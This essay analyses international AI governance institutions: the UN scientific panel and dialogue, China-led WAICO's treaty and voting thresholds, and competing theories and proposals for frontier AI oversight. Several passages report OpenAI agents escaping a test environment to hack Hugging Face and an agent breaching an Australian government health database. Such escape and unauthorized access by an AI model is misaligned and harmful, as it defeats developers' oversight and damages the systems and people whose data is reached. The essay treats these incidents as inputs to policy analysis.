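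In September 2024 the UN General Assembly agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. It set the terms for both in Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies. All UN members can discuss that evidence and their own rules at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The dialogue first met in July.

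The Assembly created both new bodies under its existing powers, as it has done with many committees. An agency like the one the experts decided against would have needed a new treaty. The resolution gives neither body the power to make rules, so Magliveras thinks that little of substance has happened at the UN and that its initiatives cannot lead to binding law.

### How WAICO came about

China signed the Bletchley declaration, but it is not a member of the OECD, the G7 or GPAI. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that emphasized national sovereignty and help for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organization at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and states signed a treaty to create it less than a year later.

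On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding an AI governance body in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the organization as independent and outside the UN system. It is a case of creation because it is separate from the UN and has a new founding treaty, and it did not replace an older body, since none lapsed.

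Guterres attended the ceremony and the next day called the new body a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. The headline is right to call the body the first if it means an organization founded by treaty to deal with AI. GPAI was also intergovernmental but had no founding treaty, and the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty that did not create its own organization.

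Five more governments, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early August there were 37 signatories. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). It also repeats a Chinese estimate that the signatories cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, but standard figures put both shares at about 40 percent. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the signatories' combined population.

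Magliveras mentions a suggestion that the organization is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued a joint statement on AI governance in 2025. Most BRICS members have signed, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa. But India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not on the August list, so China has evidently not persuaded the whole group to sign.

### The agreement

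According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement sets out what the organization is meant to do: make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology, and deal with AI's risks. Article 3 restricts the organization to civilian AI and lists its tasks. One is to match supply and demand among members, so that, for example, a ministry that wants crop-forecasting software can find a supplier. Others are to train people, encourage open-source development, align members' rules and technical standards, and help these converge with the UN's work.

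None of these tasks involves inspecting AI developers or punishing a government. Magliveras thinks the organization could still issue binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That is possible, but the functions he lists give little support for it, since they concern sharing, matching and building consensus.

Any state may join under Article 10, and the agreement sets no conditions about its political system. But the Council, made up of all members, must approve each application, so members could in principle reject a state without giving a reason. The Council may also admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. It meets in plenary every year, elects a chair taking geographical balance into account, and can set up working groups. The only other organ is a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries out the Council's decisions.

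Under Article 9, members pay a yearly contribution on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. A country in its highest class pays 50 units and one in the least developed class pays half a unit. The Council can take account of a country's level of development and ability to pay, but it has yet to adopt the financial regulations that will contain the details.

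The organization may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's aims. Companies could therefore help fund a body that coordinates rules about their products, and Magliveras describes no safeguards other than these requirements.

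Under Article 17, a member that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice, and it still owes any unpaid contributions. Leaving is therefore slower than dropping out of an informal body like the G20, but not very difficult.

### How many votes it takes

The Council can meet only if at least 20 of its 29 members, or two thirds, are present. It decides by consensus, but if the members cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, that means 14 votes.

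| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes as enough for a decision in an organization of 29, but 13 is only 65 percent of the 20 members needed for a quorum, just short of two-thirds. He also warns that in an organization of three, two members could hold a meeting and one could pass a decision alone. One vote out of two is only half, so this could happen only if the other member abstained. In the UN General Assembly, members that abstain don't count as voting, and the Council may adopt the same practice. If it does, the number of votes needed would fall when members abstain. With 20 attending and eight abstaining, eight votes would be enough.

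The two thresholds of two thirds multiply to four ninths, so in a large membership slightly less than half of the members can decide for all of them. This matters little while the Council works by consensus, but it would matter if members disagreed over a standard or an application to join.

China has no formal veto in the new organization. Each member has one vote, so China's counts the same as Lesotho's, and if all 38 members voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China chose an arrangement that lets it block major decisions alone. Its influence in the new organization will have to come from other sources, such as hosting the Secretariat and probably paying the largest share of the budget.

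### Whether it is in force

Press reports call the signatories founding members, but under Article 15 the agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

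Russia followed. On November 18, Казаков (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the prime minister had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the foreign ministry was to notify China. Acceptance has the same effect as ratification in treaty law, so China and Russia would supply two of the three required consents. No third is confirmed as of early December 2026, so the organization may not legally exist yet.

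The Shanghai agreement needs only three ratifications, which is a very low bar. Magliveras sees a risk that the body could open with three members, stay small and then start to lose them. A higher threshold has risks too. The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications and had none two summers after its adoption, while the Shanghai agreement had its first within four months. Neither China nor Russia had to get that agreement through a legislature that might reject it.

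### Mapping the field

Two studies have tried to describe these institutions as a group. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred of them in a 2025 working paper on the regime complex for AI. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarize the paper as finding that no institution ranks above the others, many are European, and there is only a weak division of labor among them. The working paper's data end before the newest bodies appeared, and they cover how institutions relate to one another more than what each is for.

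Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, take up that second question with a smaller sample. They chose 15 prominent texts and bodies to represent four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, the regional strategies of developing countries, and China's proposals. They coded each from public documents. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how wide the membership is. Another, from 0 to 5, gives a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also rated how much each text emphasizes seven kinds of principle, and combined five of the ratings in an index:

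orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1. A text scores −2 if it stresses only rights and safety, and +3 if it stresses only the other three.

| Institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
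| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPAI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western bodies have narrower memberships and emphasize rights and safety. None of the eight in the sample makes development a central aim, while six of the other seven do. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed to be open to every state and centered on development, a combination that no established global body offers, and that only China's own 2023 initiative is similar.

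Guey and colleagues state this conclusion more firmly than their scores support. UNESCO's recommendation has the widest possible membership, the top rating for development and a clearly positive orientation of +1.0. The position is empty only if the boundary falls between that score and the initiative's +1.5. They reply that UN bodies also anchor their work in human rights. That distinction is fair but one of degree, and other coders might have scored either text half a point differently. Nobody has yet checked whether a second team would assign the same scores.

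The larger problem is that Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the agreement was signed. They had to code WAICO from China's announcements and gave it the lowest score for formal structure. The agreement provides a charter, voting rules and a definition of membership, which would raise the score from 1 to at least 3, and to 5 if the planned Secretariat and budget count. The finding that WAICO has the least developed structure in the sample is therefore out of date on paper, though it will remain true in practice until the organization has staff and money.

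They anticipated this and published three testable expectations. They expected that the members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that the agreement would set no political condition for entry, and that few members would also belong to GPAI. All three have held so far. None of the 37 signatories on the August list is an OECD member, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in the 2024 GPAI partnership. This was a weak test, because reports of which regions China had invited were already circulating when they wrote.

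The three exceptions are half of the non-OECD countries in that partnership. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the Shanghai agreement, and Kenya was a founding member of the network of safety institutes before it signed in Shanghai. These governments, at least, joined China's organization without leaving the others.

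## What the theories predict for frontier AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, train them. No international body that now handles AI can inspect these companies or stop them from training a model. States could give that power to an existing body, create a new one, or keep it at the national level. Because states have not yet decided, the theories can be used to predict their choice, which is a harder test than explaining past choices.

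### Five predictions and what would contradict them

| Cause | What governments should do | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| limited search | take frontier AI to bodies that already exist and adjust them slightly, until a shock makes this unacceptable | a new treaty body in a calm period, when an existing body could have done the work |
| transaction costs | start with informal arrangements, and found a strong treaty body only if they plan far ahead | a treaty with inspectors before any informal testing arrangement |
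| reusable assets | give technical work to bodies that can test models | governments hand testing to a body that has no testers |
| control | the United States and China each stay out of a body that the other can steer | the United States joins WAICO, or China joins the network of safety institutes |
| outside options | found rivals where reform is blocked | a blocked coalition that could act alone founds nothing |

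Officials worried about a dangerous AI model will first look for a body that already deals with AI. Governments never agreed on a single one, so a Japanese official might start with the G7 and an Ethiopian official with the UN. Each will accept a small addition to that body if it seems good enough. The prediction's weak point is its reliance on a shock, because an analyst could call any event a shock if governments later acted on it. Analysts need to define a shock in advance, for example as an AI failure that kills many people or shuts down a national service.

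A shock can push governments to consider creating a powerful international body without making them agree on one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the years 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the UN in 1946, would have given an international organization control of raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but it failed.

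The cost prediction depends on how quickly rules go out of date. Suppose the three arrangements in the earlier cost example keep the same costs and delays, but AI changes so fast that each one's yearly yield shrinks by a quarter every year from the start of the talks. Over twenty years, the informal body is worth about 9, adaptation about 7 and the treaty body about −6. The treaty body would need a starting yield of more than 19 a year, instead of 7, to overtake the informal one. A government that fears a catastrophe might put the yield that high, so very high stakes, like a long horizon, can favour the treaty body.

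The reusable assets are people who know how to test advanced models, and most of those in public service work for national institutes. The network that links the institutes owns very little. Its members could offer the same staff and methods to another forum, just as a new inspectorate could hire an old one's inspectors. It is therefore easier to predict who will do the testing than which international body will receive the results.

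Control should matter most to the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, because they have the most to lose from common rules. They also have the best outside options, since each can regulate its own companies and offer partners access to its technology. A smaller country can leave a forum but can't create a replacement that would bind OpenAI or a Chinese developer. The theory of outside options therefore predicts that the United States and China will found rival bodies, or that a coalition will do so if it can bind the companies directly.

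### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | How close at hand | Cost of giving it more to do | What it could reuse | Who can steer or block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | panel and dialogue already running | low for reports, high for binding rules | 40 experts, nearly universal membership | no veto in the General Assembly, five vetoes in the Security Council |
| OECD and G7 | familiar to rich democracies | low | principles, company reports under the G7 code | members only, so China has no say |
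| G20 | leaders meet every year | low | a table with both the US and China | consensus, with an agenda set by the yearly chair |
| network of safety institutes | running since 2024 | low | testers and methods, held by the national institutes | its members, without China |
| WAICO | agreement signed, perhaps not yet in force | low for training, high for inspection | little so far | one vote each, with a Secretariat in Shanghai |
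| new agency | does not exist | high | could borrow testers from the institutes | founders would have to bargain over this |
| US-China agreement | channel and dialogue agreed in September 2026 | low | each government's access to its own companies | either side |

No candidate institution does well on every criterion. The UN has the necessary members but no testers, and the network that has testers does not include China. The G20 would take little effort to use and includes both leading powers, but it has no staff, and its work depends on which country chairs it. The United States is chair in 2026, and late in 2025 President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit. Britain takes over in 2027.

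The bilateral agreement between the United States and China is the only option in which control is not a problem, because either side can refuse. It would also cover most frontier developers, so it could work with only two members. In the earlier river example, by contrast, the founders of a new body gained little because the main polluter stayed outside. Other states would have to accept whatever the United States and China agreed.

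### Four tasks that may go to different bodies

Governments don't have to choose a single home. Scientific assessment, standards, verification and capacity building need different assets and different amounts of trust.

Assessment means collecting evidence about what AI can do and how it fails. It needs respected experts and access to published research, and it imposes no obligations on anyone. The UN panel already has the experts, and its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also led the international reports on AI safety that began with the Bletchley Park summit. With him in both roles, the two efforts are easy to keep consistent. The United States voted against the panel's appointment, but the panel can still use published American research.

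Standards are agreed methods, such as how to measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The OECD, the G7 and the network have all started work on these, and WAICO's agreement lists standards among its tasks. Control theory suggests that there will be at least two sets, because a shared method can favor whoever designed it. Cost favors a single set, since a company that sells in markets with different standards would rather run one set of tests.

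Verification is the hardest task. Checking that a company or government is keeping its promises may require entering data centers and examining unreleased models. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Cooperation on more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. If the same is true of AI, governments will send each other warnings long before they let each other test models. This prediction would be wrong if the United States and China jointly tested each other's unreleased models in the next year or two.

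Capacity building means training officials, sharing software and widening access to computing. It needs money and members but little trust, so it suits bodies with broad membership. The UN and WAICO may compete to provide it, and poorer governments can gain by accepting help from both.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a similar division as already under way, with AI governance moving forward in coalitions of like-minded states, in a narrow deal between the United States and China, and in the UN's universal processes.

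### The Security Council and the General Assembly

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the General Assembly's yearly debate that September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On September 23, France, which was chairing the Security Council, held the council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

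None of these events meets the definition of a shock given above, but together they were the most alarming series so far. Governments' positions are easier to compare side by side.

| Government | Position at the UN in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | countries should write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism to govern AI |
| United States | rapid progress is no reason to pause, and talks must not turn into global governance |
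| China | development and safety deserve equal weight, and countries should cooperate |
| Britain | governments must make AI safe, make companies transparent and guard against accidents |
| Russia | each state should decide its own controls, and talks should be among governments and by consensus |

Most of these come from Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. The American position is the clearest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A day earlier, Trump had told the Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

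Control explains only part of this. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, so nobody there could impose a rule on it. It objects at least partly to the rules themselves, and a government that wants few rules has little reason to support a body that makes them, even one it controls. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of partners in technology supply chains. He told the group that governments should not see AI mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

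China has been more open to the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. China has a veto in the Security Council, and it has WAICO as an alternative if the UN disappoints it. Control theory fits China better because its policy towards each body does vary with how much say it has there.

The American record outside AI suggests that Washington loses little by leaving. A presidential memorandum of January 2026 directed withdrawal from 66 organizations, including the UN's climate science panel, the model for several proposals on AI. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026. Other governments have good reason to believe an American threat to leave, so the usual explanation for failed bargaining, that nobody believed the threat, doesn't apply. Bargaining is difficult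 because no reform of a rule-making body would satisfy a member that doesn't want the rules.

In late November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the news agency TASS, gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, the draft supports the scientific panel and the global dialogue and confirms the UN's leading role in discussing non-military AI.

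In February, 117 countries had voted for the Assembly's choice of experts for the panel and only two had voted against it. Some of the 55 additional countries that opposed the later text probably objected to its sponsors or wording rather than to the panel, since Russia had written it with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Still, the vote shows that governments are now divided over the UN's role in AI, and the support of 79 of 193 members is a weak basis for anything that would demand much of governments.

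India and Egypt both voted for the draft, but neither was on the August list of WAICO's signatories. One explanation from control theory is that they want a forum that includes everyone and are wary of one with its staff in Shanghai. India's border dispute with China gave it another reason to hold back.

### Calls for rules outside the UN

The companies that briefed the Security Council asked for more than the American government would accept. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He also wanted fast reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments and technical experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that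 every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluating and verifying frontier models (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

A narrow ban is easy to negotiate because nearly everybody already agrees with it, and states could put it under the existing treaty on biological weapons. The standards would be harder to negotiate and raise the problem of capture, because companies have most of the knowledge that a standard-setter needs, and a standard that suits large developers may keep smaller ones out. Altman, who heads one of the established firms, told the Council that standards should not lock those firms in. That is a sensible position, but OpenAI's conduct during the drafting will show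 whether the company supports it.

France meanwhile launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, without waiting for the UN. Six countries and ten companies signed it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing where appropriate, but set no deadlines.

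In the terms of rival-institution theory, France belongs to a blocked coalition that has created an informal club that was easy to set up. Six governments without the United States could not do much about American models, but they can reach some of the developers directly by signing them up as well. This weakens a veto that the American government would otherwise hold. But a company can drop a voluntary promise as easily as a government can leave an informal club, and its own government can order it to do so.

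In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. On November 23, Al Jazeera reported, he called on countries to agree on one within a year. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. If cost and control are the main causes of states' choices, governments will produce a non-binding text by the deadline in late 2027, or none, and the oversight will be weak or missing. A binding framework with independent inspectors that both the United States and China accept would contradict both theories.

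### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely apart from two differences. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and uses "in November".

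Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on November 11 that he hoped to build a warning channel with China and exchange norms for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on guardrails, but Bessent's account includes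 neither that agreement nor the November dialogue.

The channel is a clear case of starting cheaply, since it has no treaty or common staff and probably costs less than a single summit. The standard definition of an informal organization requires at least three states, so researchers who count such bodies would leave out the channel, which may be the most important AI agreement of the year.

It has also survived open rivalry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese firms rent. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments can disagree about global rules and still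 want to know when the other's model has escaped. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The case for a new agency

Altman and two other OpenAI founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield (2024) develops this idea most fully in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing four institutions, each of which would make the next easier to achieve.

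National regulation comes first. Companies would tell their government before they train a model with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold then in use was 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as were used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Governments could later require a risk assessment, tighter security, audits of data centers and approval before release.

An International AI Agency would then align the national systems and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that members keep to the safeguards. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of institutes and the AI summits. Members would run joint tests, agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections.

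The third institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield compares to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that did not meet the agency's safeguards could not import the most advanced AI chips. The fourth is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in secure facilities.

Belfield's argument depends on frontier training being visible and concentrated. He estimates that inspectors would need to watch only five to ten companies. A leading training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many of the steps in making AI chips can be carried out by only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. If these facts hold, inspecting AI could be easier than inspecting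 nuclear material.

The chips agreement would also solve the problem of consent, at least in theory. A country would join, whether or not it liked the rules, because it would lose the chips if it stayed out. Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power describes this situation.

### The case for strengthening existing bodies

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (*Global AI governance*, 2024) think states are unlikely to agree on an ambitious new institution because AI is central to the competition between great powers, existing organizations already work badly, and governments disagree about which risks to prioritize. They recommend improving coordination among existing bodies and giving them more capacity. Klein and Patrick (*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) likewise expect several institutions with different functions rather than a single solution. Kerry, Meltzer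 and colleagues (*Network architecture for global AI policy*, 2025) prefer a network of governments, companies and experts that can adapt quickly over a single central body.

The critics of the nuclear comparison whom Hatz reviews add reasons specific to AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are one kind of military device. Software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, and experts disagree about how large the risks are. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

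The Baruch Plan is the most relevant lesson for Belfield. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. China could similarly see an agency that grows out of an American and allied network, backed by American control of chips, as a way to preserve American dominance.

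Recent events have weakened the chips argument. The United States can use chips to win a government's consent only if it is willing to sell them, and it is now withholding the best ones from China whatever China does about safety. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips they were allowed to have because China was building up its own production, though he thought it was many years behind. Each year of that effort weakens the incentives and threats available under a Secure Chips Agreement.

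Belfield could answer that his plan doesn't need China at the start, because the agency would begin among allies and agreements with adversaries would wait until the last phase of the joint project. He also says the path is long and that the nuclear regime took decades to build. But frontier models change within months, and the treaty body in the cost example lost its value because its benefits came late. His argument therefore holds only if the stakes are very high or the early steps are useful on their own.

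Advocates of existing bodies also face a problem, because none of those bodies can make a company open its data center to an inspector, and better coordination among them would not create that power. If the danger is a secret training run, annual reports and shared definitions won't reveal it. Advocates can reply that national governments have the power to inspect and could exchange results through the network or a bilateral channel. That is enough if each government trusts the others' inspectors, but an international agency is meant for cases where they don't.

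Belfield's proposed agency would start as an existing network, so for several years both camps would recommend more joint testing, common safeguards and better-staffed institutes. They disagree about whether members should later give the network a treaty and inspectors. The UN's advisory experts left that question open in 2024.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, after training and outside any national testing program. A rule based on the amount of computation would have identified the company but not the escape, and approval before release would have come too late. Incident reporting fits this kind of failure better and needs no new agency. The companies, Bengio and both leading governments now support it.

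### Where the theories disagree

The search theory predicts few new bodies, while the cost theory predicts many that are easy to set up. The cost theory has fit AI better, since governments created new informal arrangements even when the OECD and the UN were available and willing.

WAICO is a problem for both theories. China and its partners founded a treaty organization before any great shock, mostly to do work the UN could also have done. The low demands on members can explain part of this, because the agreement needs only three ratifications and its members gave the organization no inspectors. Control explains more, since China gets a headquarters and an agenda it helped to write. The theory of rival institutions fits less neatly than one might expect, because its decision path starts with a failed reform, and China was never in the OECD or the G7 to attempt one.

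The reusable-assets and control theories make opposite predictions about testing. If states care most about reusable assets, China should want to join the network, because that is where the methods are. If they care most about control, China will stay out and build its own. Bessent's wish to exchange testing norms directly with China suggests a third result, in which the two countries share expertise without China joining. An analyst who looked only at the network would miss this result, but the asset theory explains it easily, because testers and methods can move outside the network.

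### Predictions and hindsight

Some of these predictions fit the record because the record helped to shape them, and they would have been much harder to make in 2019. Anyone who knows that governments have founded summits, partnerships and networks can derive "informal bodies first" from transaction costs, but could have derived the opposite with little trouble. Likewise, WAICO already existed on paper when the control and rivalry predictions took the form given here.

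Belfield's path is a fairer test, because he published it in September 2024. The institutes have taken his early steps toward an agency by testing frontier models and forming a network that runs joint exercises. The next step was to develop safeguards through the summits, but the summits turned to other subjects and the network dropped "safety" from its name. The asset theory would have predicted the early steps. Progress stopped where governments would have had to accept rules, and there control and disagreement about policy become the main explanations.

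The most useful evidence will come from choices that the theories predict differently. If China's testers joined the network's joint exercises, that would support explanations based on assets over those based on control. If a third state ratified WAICO and WAICO's Council then adopted testing standards for frontier models, the body would be doing more than its low cost suggests. The G20 is another test case because it includes both leading powers and changes its chair every year. If control of the agenda matters, its statements on AI should change noticeably between the American summit in Miami and the British one in 2027, even though its membership will be nearly the same.
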